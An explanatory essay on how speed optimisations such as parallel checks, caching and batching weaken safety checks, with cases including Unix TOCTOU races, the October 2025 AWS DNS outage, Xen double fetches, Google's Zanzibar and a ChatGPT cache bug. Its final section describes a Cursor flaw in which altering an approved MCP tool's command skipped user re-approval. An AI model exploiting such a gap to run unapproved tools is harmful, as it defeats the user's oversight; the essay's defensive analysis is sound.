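# How performance optimisations weaken safety checks in deployed systems

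## What a safety check promises and why its timing matters

A safety check is a test whose result decides whether an act may go ahead. An operating system compares a user's name with a list before it opens a file, and a payment service looks for signs of fraud before it moves money. Companies that deploy AI agents (AI models that act through tools such as files, browsers and payment services) run similar tests before those agents act. The result of a check, allow or refuse, is its verdict. The act it permits or prevents is the guarded act, and the system should wait for the verdict before allowing it.

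Waiting for a safety check to finish can slow a program, sometimes a lot. *Parallelizing Security Checks on Commodity Hardware* (Nightingale, Peek and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of taint analysis, a check that follows untrusted data through a running program and can slow it by a factor of ten or more. Engineers therefore try to shorten the wait by reusing old results, starting work early, handling checks in groups, or letting checks finish in the background. Such changes can leave the check itself untouched but alter when it runs relative to everything around it. As a result, a check can run on every request and give the right answer each time but still prevent nothing.

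The classic rule about what checks must cover comes from Multics, a shared computer system whose designers began work in the 1960s. Saltzer (1974), *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, lists five design principles, including "Check every access to every object for current authority." Whenever a Multics program tried to reach a stored object, the system compared the identity behind the program with the object's access list and denied access if there was no match. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named this principle complete mediation, the term still used today. They said the checks must apply during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and that designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering an earlier result.

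Complete mediation mostly concerns whether a system checks every access. A system can do this and still fail if a check examines the wrong thing, or if its result is out of date or comes too late.

### Binding, freshness and precedence

Binding is the condition that the thing acted on is the thing that was checked. In US vehicle emissions testing, it can fail even when the other conditions hold. *Clean scanning definition*, from the legal wording website Law Insider, covers an inspector who enters one car's details into the analyser and then tests a different car. The test is real and recent, and the pass is issued before anyone relies on it, but the result belongs to another vehicle. EPA, the US environmental regulator, describes a technique that can detect when the vehicle information entered does not match the test results. In Nevada, its investigators focused on ten inspectors who had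 each issued as many as 780 fraudulent certificates between November 2007 and early 2009.

Freshness requires the verdict to still be true when the act happens. The MOT, the United Kingdom's roadworthiness test for cars, illustrates the problem. *The MOT certificate*, a page on the Northern Ireland government's website, nidirect, explains that the certificate confirms that the vehicle met minimum standards when it was tested, and does not mean that it will stay roadworthy for the life of the certificate. A car that passes in March can have a bald tyre by August. The driver would then be relying on an outdated verdict, despite having the right certificate for the right car and obtaining it before setting out.

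Engineers have a more exact version of this. IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a 2023 specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, deals with computers that must prove to other computers what state they are in. Evidence counts as fresh if it still reflects the machine's latest state, and a verdict on that evidence should also rest on the latest version of the rules. The party relying on the verdict can apply a simple test:

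time of the act − time of the verdict < threshold

The left-hand side of the formula is the check-to-use window, the time between a check and the act that relies on it. The relying party picks the threshold. No threshold removes the problem entirely, because the machine's state can change immediately after the check, and the IETF's stated aim is only to narrow the window to a length the relying party will accept. A new verdict can also rest on old facts, for instance when a machine records a value at start-up and signs it much later. The relevant age is then the age of the fact when the verdict was issued plus the age of the verdict.

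Precedence means that the verdict arrives before any effect that cannot be undone. A pharmacist who hands over a medicine before looking up the customer's allergies violates this condition. Even if the pharmacist then opens the right, up-to-date record and gets the correct answer, it comes too late if the customer has already swallowed the tablet.

### Prevention and detection

A check that satisfies precedence can prevent an act. A check that runs afterwards can only detect it. Specialists in formal verification, who prove properties of systems mathematically, keep these two apart with some care. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), define a "precedence" pattern, in which one event must always come before another, and a "response" pattern, in which one event must always follow another. With P for the guarded act and S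 for an "allow" verdict, their formula for precedence over a whole run of the system is:

◇P → (¬P U (S ∧ ¬P))

In words, if the act ever happens (◇P), then it does not happen until (U) a moment when the verdict has come and the act still has not. A rule that every refund must eventually get a fraud review is a response property, and a shop could obey it while paying out every fraudulent refund. *Precedence Property Pattern*, an entry in an online catalogue of these patterns, explains that response and precedence are not equivalent because response permits effects without causes, while precedence permits causes without effects. What precedence permits is harmless for a safety check, since it only means that the system may obtain an "allow" and then do nothing with it.

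Dwyer and colleagues point out that the formula does not require a separate S for each P. One "allow" at nine in the morning satisfies it for every refund that day, to any customer and for any amount. Besides order, the guarantee therefore needs binding, which ties the verdict to a particular refund, and freshness, which limits how long the verdict stays valid.

Detection is still useful. EPA's technique let investigators find inspectors who had already issued false certificates, and the prospect of getting caught presumably discourages others. Detection works less well where the harm is quick and permanent. Nightingale and colleagues judge that detecting an attack on a computer after the damage "is of little use", because the effects are often very hard to undo.

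### The release point

How late a safety check can safely run depends on what the system can undo. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, covers systems that recover from a failure by returning to an earlier saved state, a process called rollback. Rollback can work well inside the system, but it cannot reverse effects outside it, such as a character already printed or cash already dispensed.

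The release point is the moment when an effect leaves the part of the system that can still undo it. When this happens depends on the system's design. For example, an operating system that keeps a record of a file's old contents can restore them after a change, but it must also trace whatever the change has affected since. Elnozahy and colleagues describe the same requirement for messages. If the sender returns to a state from before it sent a message, the receiver must return to a state from before it received the message, or their histories will contradict each other.

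Precedence requires the verdict to arrive before the release point. The system can still legitimately save time by starting work before the verdict, as long as it holds its output until the check passes.

### A refund, in three arrangements

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's AI agent for a refund. Checking whether the order qualifies takes 300 milliseconds (ms). The agent needs 150 ms to choose a refund, and the payment service needs 50 ms to issue it. Nobody can recall the money after that, so the release point is when the payment service issues the refund.

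| Arrangement | Agent has chosen | Verdict arrives | Refund goes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check, then choose, then issue | 450 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms |
| Check runs alongside, nothing held back | 150 ms | 300 ms | 200 ms |
| Check runs alongside, refund held until the verdict | 150 ms | 300 ms | 350 ms |

A blocking check runs in sequence with the agent's work, and the guarded act waits for it to finish. A parallel check runs at the same time as the agent's work. If nothing holds back the refund, it goes out 100 ms before the verdict. If the verdict is "refuse", the shop's log will show a correct refusal, but the customer will already have the money.

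Holding the refund until the verdict arrives keeps most of the benefit of the parallel design. The agent finishes choosing at 150 ms, waits for the verdict at 300 ms, and the refund goes out at 350 ms. This is 150 ms faster than the strict sequence, and the shop loses nothing, since the agent only does its choosing while the check runs. Dropping the hold saves another 150 ms, entirely by not waiting for the check.

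If the check takes C, the choice takes D and issuing the refund takes I, the total time is C + D + I in sequence, D + I in parallel with nothing held back, and max(C, D) + I in parallel with the refund held until the check finishes. Holding the refund therefore adds C − D when the check is slower than the choice, and nothing otherwise. With a 100 ms check, both parallel designs send the refund at 200 ms, after the verdict has arrived. An engineer testing on a quiet system could therefore see the unheld version behave correctly every time. If heavy load later slows the check to 300 ms, that version will send the refund before the verdict arrives, even though the code hasn't changed.

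The same example illustrates the other two conditions, freshness and binding. In the strict sequence, the verdict is already 150 ms old when the payment service starts work at 450 ms. In the held version, the service starts as soon as the verdict arrives, so the held design is better on freshness as well as speed, at least by this measure. But the check starts before the agent has chosen an amount, so its verdict covers the order but not the amount. If the shop's rule concerns the amount, binding requires the check to wait until 150 ms. Its verdict then arrives at 450 ms and a properly held refund goes out at 500 ms, so running things in parallel saves no time.

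A later release point would give the check more time. If the payment service allowed cancellation for one second after issue, the unheld refund would stay reversible until 1,200 ms. A verdict at 300 ms would then come in time, provided that some part of the system cancelled the payment if the check refused it.

### When the check itself breaks

Safety checks sometimes crash or take so long that the system stops waiting for a result. The system fails closed if it then blocks the action being checked, and fails open if it allows the action.

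Saltzer argued for refusing access by default because a faulty mechanism that refuses too much is noticed quickly, while one that allows too much may escape notice. But refusal can also do harm. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms, *fail safe* means stopping in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property and life, although the failure "still might cause a security compromise". For example, an electric lock on a fire exit should open when the power fails, even if a thief can then walk in. Saltzer, however, used "fail-safe" for a default that refuses access.

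For the refund, failing closed seems right because delaying a customer is a smaller loss than sending money to a fraudster. The shop can choose to fail closed with either the blocking design or the held design. The unheld design fails open whatever setting the engineers chose, because the refund has already gone out by the time anyone learns that the check has crashed.

### Four ways to save time

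Caching stores a result for reuse, which avoids working it out again, but caching a verdict puts freshness at risk. Speculative execution, or speculation, does work before the system has established whether it is wanted or allowed, and discards the work if not. This keeps the machine from sitting idle, but it puts precedence at risk if any effect escapes before the work is discarded. Batching handles several items together, which spreads a fixed overhead across the group, but it puts precedence at risk when an act goes ahead while its check waits for the rest of the batch. Asynchronous processing starts a task and carries on without waiting for it to finish, so slow steps don't hold up quick ones. It puts precedence at risk when the check is the task left running, and freshness and binding at risk when the approved act waits in a queue.

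Engineers who describe these techniques often acknowledge the trade-offs. The IETF calls some flexibility on freshness a key component for caching and reusing evidence and verdicts, especially on devices with limited energy. Nightingale and colleagues group checks into intervals of 25 to 50 ms because copying a program's state for each check would add too much overhead, but longer intervals let the program run further ahead of its checks. Elnozahy and colleagues report a similar trade-off for recovery logs. A program that writes them in the background runs faster when nothing fails but is harder to restore after a crash.

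## When the thing checked changes before it is used

A check can give the right answer and still lead to the wrong action if the thing checked changes before it is used. Security engineers call this flaw TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use". *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes a program that checks an object for some characteristic and then acts as if the characteristic still held, when it no longer does. Two American studies of operating-system security, RISOS in 1976 and the Protection Analysis project in 1978, had already classed this as a timing flaw. The flaw also occurs between database transactions and in AI agents that act on an outdated view of a web page.

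### One name, two files

The classic case comes from Unix, the family of operating systems on which Linux is modelled. Some Unix programs run with the administrator's full powers even when an ordinary user starts them. Suppose such a program lets the user name a file in which to save its output. Because the program itself can overwrite almost any file, it first checks with the operating system that the user has permission to write to the file with that name. If so, it opens the file by the same name and starts writing.

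The weakness comes from using the file name twice, first to check the file and then to open it. Each time a program uses a name, Unix looks up each directory in it in turn until it reaches the file. If another user changes what the name refers to after the check, the program uses the administrator's powers to open and write to a file that the system never checked. Both lookups work correctly, and the check was right about the original file, but binding has failed because that result doesn't apply to the file the program writes to.

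Bishop and Dilger split the flaw into two conditions. The programming condition is that the code leaves an interval between two steps, where the later step relies on the earlier one. The environmental condition is that somebody untrustworthy can change what the name refers to during that interval. For a file f that the system reaches through directories d₁ to dₙ, they write:

w(d₁/…/dₙ/f) = w(d₁) ∨ … ∨ w(dₙ) ∨ w(f)

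Here w is true if an untrusted user could switch that part of the route during the interval, and ∨ means "or". One badly protected directory therefore makes the whole name unreliable. The same program can be safe on one computer and unsafe on another, because the programming condition depends on the code but the environmental condition depends on how the administrator has set up the directories.

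This makes the flaw hard to find by reading code. Bishop and Dilger ran a prototype search tool on sendmail, a mail program that attackers had broken into before. It flagged 24 suspicious intervals, and inspection by hand ruled out all but five. One of the five could expose other users' confidential files or mail, and the next version fixed it on systems that had the necessary feature. Bishop and Dilger also showed that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it contains an exploitable flaw of this kind.

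### Flaws that look similar

A recent audit helps to distinguish TOCTOU from similar bugs. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, has been replacing its basic GNU file tools with versions written in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. According to Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils*, the security firm Zellic found 113 issues in the new tools. In *uutils coreutils CVEs*, Funk (2026) lists the 44 that received entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Funk contributes to the older GNU tools and admits that he may be overestimating the practical impact.

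Some of the entries are ordinary bugs in a check. The tool that changes file permissions had a safeguard against accidentally changing the entire file system, but it recognised only one way of writing the top directory's name. Other ways of writing it would have got past the safeguard even if nothing changed between the check and the operation, so making the check faster or repeating it would not have helped.

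Other entries involve a race but no check whose result could go out of date. For example, the tool that creates directories made a supposedly private directory with looser permissions and then tightened them, so other users could briefly get in.

The copying tool had a true TOCTOU flaw, which shows that experienced programmers were still introducing this flaw into new code fifty years after RISOS. The tool checked whether a file was a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another one), then opened it by name even if it had since been replaced by a link. Rust does not prevent this, because any other program can change the file system between the check and the opening. Because of such flaws, Ubuntu kept the GNU tools for copying, moving and deleting files in its April 2026 release. *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* (Holwerda, 2026) reports that the developers have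 since fixed them.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

A stale check can cause an outage without an attacker. On the night of 19 October 2025, one at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, cut off DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that turns internet names into numerical addresses. AWS updates its DNS records automatically because traffic and equipment keep changing. A component called the DNS Planner writes plans that list which machines should receive traffic and what share each should get. Three DNS Enactors, in separate data-centre zones, apply the plans through Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. They work independently so that a failure in one zone does not stop the updates.

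A plan covers several endpoints, which are the names that customers connect to, and an Enactor works through them one after another. Before it starts, it makes a one-time check that its plan is newer than the plan applied last. Normally it finishes soon afterwards. That night one Enactor fell far behind, and a faster one overtook it:

| Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan at the regional endpoint |
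| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks that its plan is newer, and passes | – | An earlier plan |
| Waits and retries at several endpoints | Applies a much newer plan to every endpoint | The newest plan |
| Applies its old plan to the regional endpoint | Starts cleaning up old plans | The slow Enactor's old plan |
| – | Deletes the slow Enactor's plan as out of date | None |

When the plan disappeared, so did every IP address for the regional endpoint. Programs that looked up DynamoDB in Northern Virginia got an empty answer and could not open new connections.

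Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, later explained the delay in a talk (Kazuya published an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*). Enactors take turns at each endpoint, and if an endpoint is busy, the Enactor waits and tries again. The waiting is usually spread fairly evenly, but this time the same Enactor repeatedly lost its turn while the Planner kept producing new plans. Howard's team had allowed for an Enactor occasionally putting back a slightly older plan, which would do no harm because the next update would replace it and the clean-up spared recent plans. They had not imagined a plan this old. In effect, the system relied on a limit to how old a plan could be, but no code enforced it.

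The automation could not repair the damage either, because each update had to save a pointer to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could restore it, and the update failed when that plan was missing. The empty record appeared at 11:48 pm Pacific time. Engineers restored the DNS information by hand at 2:25 am, and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes. Other effects lasted much longer. AWS's service for renting virtual machines had lost track of many of its servers, and a backlog built up during its recovery. AWS dates the end of the event to 2:20 pm, about fourteen and a half hours after it began. Gergely Orosz, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, reports that the messaging app Signal stopped working and that Slack and Zoom had problems.

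AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning them back on. According to Howard, the team had a validated fix on 22 October and had installed it in every region by 28 October.

Repeating the check at each endpoint would almost certainly have helped in this instance. The newer plan was already in place at the regional endpoint when the slow Enactor got there, so a fresh comparison would have led it to reject the old one. The check-to-use window would have shrunk from the whole run, including waits and retries, to the moment between one comparison and one update. The fast Enactor could still have applied its plan in that moment, but only with very unlucky timing.

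The clean-up also had a weakness. It correctly identified the plan as old, but an old plan is safe to delete only if it isn't active, and the slow Enactor had just made this one active. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, tested the rule that the active plan must never be deleted, using software that tries every possible order of steps. In the failing order, the fast Enactor applies plan 4 and begins its clean-up, the slow one makes plan 3 active, and the clean-up then deletes plan 3. The failure disappeared when Younas made the relevant steps indivisible. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, got the same result with a different tool, finding a race when receiving, applying and cleaning up were separate steps but none when an Enactor did all its work in one step. Both models are simplified reconstructions made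 with hindsight, but their order of events matches AWS's account.

Demirbas writes that the steps were separate "for performance reasons", but this is his inference. AWS gives no reason for checking only once, and Howard says the original design was correct and the code had drifted from it over time. The outage is good evidence that relying on an out-of-date check result can cause a failure, but not that anybody traded safety for speed.

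### A gap that a compiler opened

In another case, an optimisation clearly opened the gap. Xen is software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. A virtual machine, or guest, uses the real disk or network card by leaving requests in memory that it shares with a more privileged program, which checks them and carries them out. Felix Wilhelm, who discovered the flaws, explains in Insinuator's *Xen XSA 155* (2015) that shared memory is much faster than sending messages because it involves less copying. However, it also lets the guest alter a request while the privileged program is handling it.

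A careful programmer can deal with this by reading the request once, then checking and using that one value. But before the program runs, a compiler translates the source code and rearranges it for speed. Compilers normally assume that ordinary memory stays the same unless the program itself changes it. Under that assumption, keeping a value and fetching it from memory again give the same result, and fetching it again is sometimes more convenient.

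When memory is shared with a guest, the guest may change a value between the compiled code's two reads, so the code can check one value and act on another. Engineers call this a double fetch. The one in Wilhelm's example was not visible in the source code. The compiled version read a command number to check that it was in the allowed range, then read it again to choose which code to run.

The Xen Project's security advisory XSA-155, *paravirtualized drivers incautious about shared memory contents* (2015), warned that a malicious guest might crash the whole computer or gain higher privileges, and that only the patches would help. The patches make the privileged program copy each request into its private memory, then check and use only the copy. In *backends*, a note accompanying one of the patches, Beulich (2015) describes the aim as guaranteeing "one time reads" of the shared contents.

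Even this repair depends on the compiler. The advisory describes a bug in some versions of the gcc compiler that could make the copying ineffective for data made up entirely of bitfields, which are small values packed together bit by bit. Xen's own requests did not use bitfields this way, but according to the advisory, other developers should check theirs.

Most double fetches are harmless. *Automated Detection, Exploitation, and Elimination of Double-Fetch Bugs using Modern CPU Features* (2017) reserves the term "double-fetch bug" for those that somebody could exploit by changing the data at the right time. It describes earlier work in which researchers spent several days examining 90 double fetches by hand and found three such bugs, an even lower proportion than for the sendmail intervals. Searching the source code cannot find every double fetch, since some exist only after compilation.

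### Keeping hold of what was checked

A common repair is to replace a changeable name with a stable reference, as Xen does with its private copy. Unix has always had such a reference for files, the file descriptor, which is a number the system gives a program when it opens a file. The number stays attached to that file whatever happens to the name. Bishop and Dilger show that the binding flaw cannot arise if the check and the use both use the descriptor, or if the first step turns the name into a descriptor and the second uses it. In practice this often means opening the file, checking the open file, and only then reading or writing.

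The file-moving tool in the Rust audit looked up the file's name again for each security label it copied, instead of using a stable reference, so the moved file could end up with a mixture of labels from different files. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35354* (2026) records fixes in both of that year's releases.

A program can use stable references only where the system provides them and the programmer remembers to use them. The Rust tools contained a module that used descriptors instead of names, but according to Funk's list it was active only on Linux, which left macOS and FreeBSD exposed.

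A more basic limit is that a descriptor ensures the program uses the same file it checked, but not that the result of the check still holds. A descriptor can keep working after its holder loses the right to use it. The Rust copying tool sometimes created a file with loose permissions and restricted them later. Anyone who opened the file in between could keep reading it, because the system did not apply the new permissions to descriptors that were already open. The contents of an open file can also change. A private copy solves that problem, but it can go out of date as soon as it is made. This is fine for a request, because the program can treat the copy as the request. A copy is less helpful for a bank balance, because the payment has to come out of the real account.

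### Making the check part of the act

A stronger repair is to merge the check and the act it guards into one atomic operation, which takes effect either completely or not at all, with nothing else happening between its parts. For example, a program that tests whether a file name is free and then creates the file leaves a gap in which another program can take the name. The program can remove this gap by telling the operating system to create the file only if the name is free, which combines the test and the creation in one operation.

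The AWS system that failed had an atomic check. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard says an Enactor reserves an endpoint by placing a lock, a small record in Route 53 with the Enactor's name and an expiry time. Each batch of changes begins with an instruction to delete the lock exactly as the Enactor last read it. If another Enactor has taken over, the lock no longer matches and Route 53 rejects the entire batch. Howard says this part worked well.

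The comparison of plans did not have the same protection. It seems an Enactor could have closed the gap at that endpoint by comparing the plans after taking the lock and going ahead only if its own was newer. Another Enactor would have had to take the lock before changing the plan, and Route 53 would then have rejected the slower Enactor's batch.

For the online shop's refund, the equivalent is an instruction to pay only if the order is still marked as returned. An atomic operation can only cover things that the same system controls, so this works if one database holds both the order and the payment, but not if the payment service belongs to another company and has no access to the shop's orders. Long atomic operations also make other operations wait. Demirbas notes that the Enactors' slow updates could block one another if each run were a single step.

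Opening the file first does not solve the problem when a program needs to test a user's right to a file, because the Unix request for that test takes a name, not a descriptor. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, proved that no fix for this case can be both portable (works on any Unix system) and deterministic (certain to work every time) unless the operating system offers programs a new feature.

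### Why a shorter window is still open

Where an atomic operation is unavailable, a program can at least check again just before it acts. This can be very effective against accidents. Suppose that something changes a record once an hour on average, at random moments. The chance of a change within a window of w seconds is then:

1 − e^(−w/3600)

That comes to about 15% for a window of ten minutes. If a second check cuts the window to ten milliseconds, the probability falls to about 1 in 360,000. A service that performs a million of these operations a day would still get about three of them wrong.

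The calculation is much less reassuring when an attacker wants the check to fail, because they can try repeatedly. At a thousand attempts a second, odds of 1 in 360,000 give a better-than-even chance of success within six minutes. In Wilhelm's Xen example, the two readings were only two machine instructions apart, yet Insinuator reports that an attacker could win the race in less than two minutes on a computer with several processor cores.

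Attackers can also improve their odds by manipulating the timing. *ExpRace*, a study of races inside operating systems, tested ten real flaws that were hard to exploit. Ordinary attempts failed on all ten for 24 hours, but attempts that manipulated the timing succeeded on every one within 10 to 118 seconds. A system that survives a day of testing may therefore still have a narrow window.

Dean and Hu hoped to get around their own impossibility result with a fix that works with high probability, by making an attacker win several races in a row. If an attacker wins each race with probability p, and the races are independent, the chance of winning n of them is pⁿ. With p at 1% and five races, that is one in ten billion. But if the attacker can control the timing to raise p to 99%, the chance is about 95%, and the extra checks achieve very little. Borisov and Johnson replied in a paper with the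 same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. They found an attack that beat the defence with very high probability, then broke a stronger version that added random variations. They concluded that programs with special privileges should never use that Unix test.

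## When an old verdict is reused: caching

Caching deliberately lengthens the window between check and use, which repairs for TOCTOU flaws shorten. A system may reuse a stored verdict minutes or hours after the check. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted proposals to remember verdicts "examined skeptically", but allowed them if the system systematically updates the remembered results when somebody's authority changes.

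A cache finds a stored verdict by its key, the set of details that identify the question, such as the user, the file and the operation. If the verdict depends only on what is in the key, it stays correct and can be safely reused. For example, a fixed rule that passwords must have at least twelve characters always gives the same verdict on the same password. But if the verdict also depends on something outside the key, such as whether an employee still works for the company, it can become wrong while the key stays the same.

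### A cache that stays correct

*Draco* (Skarlatos, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a sound cache for one of the most frequently run checks in computing. Programs use system calls to ask the operating system to open files, send data and so on. A Linux feature called Seccomp checks each call against a filter, which lists the calls a program may make and sometimes the arguments (the values passed with a call) it may use. The filter is a long series of tests, which Seccomp repeats in order at every call.

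Most of that work is repetition. In the large applications the team measured, 20 system calls accounted for 86% of all calls, and programs often made a given call with three or fewer different sets of arguments. Draco therefore keeps a table of calls that have already passed the filter. If a new call and its arguments match an entry exactly, Draco allows the call without running the filter. Otherwise the filter runs, and Draco adds the call to the table if the filter allows it.

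The team compared running times against a system that made no checks. The applications included web servers and databases, and the small tests mostly made system calls.

| Workload and checks | Extra time, Seccomp | Extra time, Draco in software | Extra time, Draco in hardware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications, calls and arguments | 14% | 10% | About 1% |
| Small tests, calls and arguments | 25% | 18% | About 1% |
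| Applications, twice as many checks | 21% | 10% | About 1% |
| Small tests, twice as many checks | 42% | 23% | About 1% |

The hardware figures come from a simulation, since no processor contains Draco's circuits. For the software measurements, the team switched off several Linux protections against processor flaws because those protections slow the machine down, so the percentages would probably differ on an ordinary server.

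Draco's shortcut is sound because the filter's answer depends only on the call and its arguments, and the filter does not change while the program runs. Each program has its own table, so one program cannot use another's approvals. Seccomp does not check arguments that are pointers (addresses of data stored elsewhere in memory), because a malicious program could change the data after the check, much as a Xen guest could change a request in shared memory. Draco therefore never stores a verdict that depends on data outside the key.

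A cache like this can even make a system safer, because faster checks make strict filters more practical. According to Skarlatos and colleagues, security specialists know that checking arguments matters, but current systems check few of them because doing so is slow. The standard filter in Docker, a popular tool for running programs in isolation, allows 358 system calls and checks seven argument values. The filters the team tailored to single applications allowed 50 to 100 calls and checked far more arguments.

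### How long a withdrawn permission survives

A cached approval can remain in force after a person's access rights change. Suppose a service caches an "allow" for 300 seconds, and an administrator revokes the permission at a random moment in that time. The service will keep accepting the revoked permission for 150 seconds on average and 300 at most. If the holder sends two requests a second, the service wrongly approves 300 requests on average and up to 600. For a cache lifetime of T seconds and r requests a second, the number of wrongly approved requests is rT/2 on average and rT at most.

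API Gateway, an AWS product that passes requests to customers' online services, can cache the verdicts of a customer's own access check. AWS's *authorizerResultTtlInSeconds* gives a default lifetime of 300 seconds and a maximum of an hour. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can ask an outside service whether to authorise a request. Kubernetes' *kube-apiserver Configuration (v1beta1)* gives a default of five minutes for cached approvals and 30 seconds for cached refusals. An outdated approval is usually more dangerous than an outdated refusal, yet by default it can last ten times as long. The documentation gives no reason, but one may be that people tend to complain when they can't use access they have just received, and seldom complain about keeping access they should have lost.

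A shorter lifetime costs less speed than one might expect. With two steady requests a second, one check serves 2T requests, so the cache avoids a fraction 1 − 1/(2T) of the checks:

| Cache lifetime | Checks avoided | Wrongful approvals, average | Wrongful approvals, maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 99.99% | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| 300 seconds | 99.8% | 300 | 600 |
| 30 seconds | 98.3% | 30 | 60 |
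| 5 seconds | 90% | 5 | 10 |
| 1 second | 50% | 1 | 2 |

Shortening the cache lifetime from 300 seconds to five cuts the worst case from 600 wrongful approvals to ten, and the cache still avoids 90% of checks. A long lifetime is easier to justify when requests are rare. At one request a minute, a five-second cache avoids no checks, while a 300-second cache avoids 80% and risks at most five wrongful approvals.

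Two design details can make an old permission last longer than this calculation suggests. Some caches restart an entry's timer each time somebody uses it, so a user who sends two requests a second keeps the old permission indefinitely. Caches can also sit in front of other caches. If each keeps answers for 300 seconds, the outer one may copy an answer that is already 300 seconds old, and the permission can last for 600 seconds. A similar delay occurs when an operating system postpones removing a device's permission to use memory.

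### Google's Zanzibar and the "new enemy"

Even a few seconds of staleness can be too much. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres et al., 2019) describes the system that controls who can see what in Google services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. The system held more than two trillion permission entries and answered more than ten million queries a second. Google kept copies of the data in over 30 places around the world so that a nearby server could answer, but a distant copy can lag slightly behind. Using the latest data for every check would have required slow exchanges between continents.

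In an example from Google's engineers, Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material to it. If the server nearest Bob checks his access against data from before the removal, he can read what Charlie wrote. The engineers call this the "new enemy" problem, in which the system applies an old permission to new content. It can also arise when a system ignores the order of permission changes. Alice might remove Bob from a folder before Charlie moves new documents into it. If the server has registered Charlie's change but not hers, Bob could read those documents.

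Zanzibar prevents this with a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp. When Charlie saves the new material, the application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document. Zanzibar answers from the latest permission data and returns a zookie, and the application stores it with the new version. Whenever somebody asks to read that version, the application sends the zookie along, and Zanzibar must use permission data at least as recent as the timestamp. Therefore:

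time of the permission data ≥ time of the new content > time of Bob's removal

The second part holds because Google's database gives later timestamps to changes that depend on earlier ones, even if Alice and Charlie coordinated by phone. Suppose Alice removes Bob at 10:00:00 and Charlie saves the document at 10:00:04. Bob tries to open it at 10:00:06, when the nearest copy of the permissions dates from 09:59:58. The zookie requires data from 10:00:04 or later, so the server has to get fresher data from elsewhere. That data shows Bob's removal, so the server refuses him access.

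This has little effect on performance because people mostly read things that nobody has changed in the last few seconds. Local copies can usually handle a check whose zookie is more than ten seconds old, and such checks outnumbered those with newer zookies by about a hundred to one.

Zanzibar also caches verdicts, and it includes the time of the permission data in the cache key. A cached verdict that Bob could read a document at 09:59:50 therefore stays true even if he later loses access. Since exact timestamps would make almost every key unique, Zanzibar rounds them up to a coarser step, such as one or ten seconds, so that many checks can share an answer. Rounding up never gives a reader older data than the zookie requires. On the server that receives a delegated check, the cache answers only 10% of checks, and another 12% wait for an identical check already in progress. But Pang and colleagues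 say that the caching prevents 500,000 internal requests a second from overloading servers that hold popular entries.

The guarantee is narrower than instant revocation, because Bob might still open the old version of the document for a short time. That matters less, since he could have read it before. The guarantee also depends on applications storing the zookie and sending it back. If a request arrives without one, Zanzibar uses a reasonably recent copy of the permissions. Zanzibar checks permission to edit more strictly, using the latest data every time.

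### Other people's data in ChatGPT

A cache can also fail when its data is fresh. In March 2023 some ChatGPT users saw titles from other people's chat histories, and OpenAI took the service offline. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the problem to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library that connected the company's servers to a cache of user information. OpenAI used the cache so that its servers didn't have to query the main database for every request.

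The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache. On each connection, requests went into one queue and answers came out of another, and a server treated the next answer as the reply to its own request. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, that answer stayed in the connection. The next request on the connection, possibly for a different user, could receive it. This usually caused an error, but the server accepted the leftover data if it was of the expected type.

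At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused many more cancellations. Over the next nine hours, the bug may have exposed the payment-related information of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in that period. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of payment cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believes that the number of people whose data somebody else actually saw was extremely low.

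This was a binding failure, in which a server could ask for one user's data and receive another's. A shorter cache lifetime would not have solved the problem, because even recent data could belong to the wrong user. The cache held user data rather than verdicts, but the same mix-up in a cache of verdicts could give one user another's "allow". Caching was only partly to blame, as the bug lay in how the library handled cancelled requests on shared connections.

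OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and added checks that the data returned by the cache matches the requesting user. These checks are redundant as long as the library works, but they would also catch mix-ups with other causes.

### Cursor's approval by name

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. It can start outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. A configuration file in each project lists every tool's name and the command that starts it, and Cursor asks the user to approve a tool before running it. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the approval only to the name. If someone later changed the command, Cursor ran the new one without asking again.

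*Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (CVE, 2025), the entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, confirms the flaw in Cursor versions up to 1.2.4 and rates its severity 7.2 out of 10. To exploit it, an attacker needed permission to change the shared project or a way to change files on the user's computer. On 4 August 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no exploitation of the flaw.

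The mistake resembles the Unix file-name flaw, but a Unix attacker often has to act within a fraction of a second, while Cursor's approval had no time limit. The cached approval's key was incomplete because it contained only the name, while the user's verdict depended on the command.

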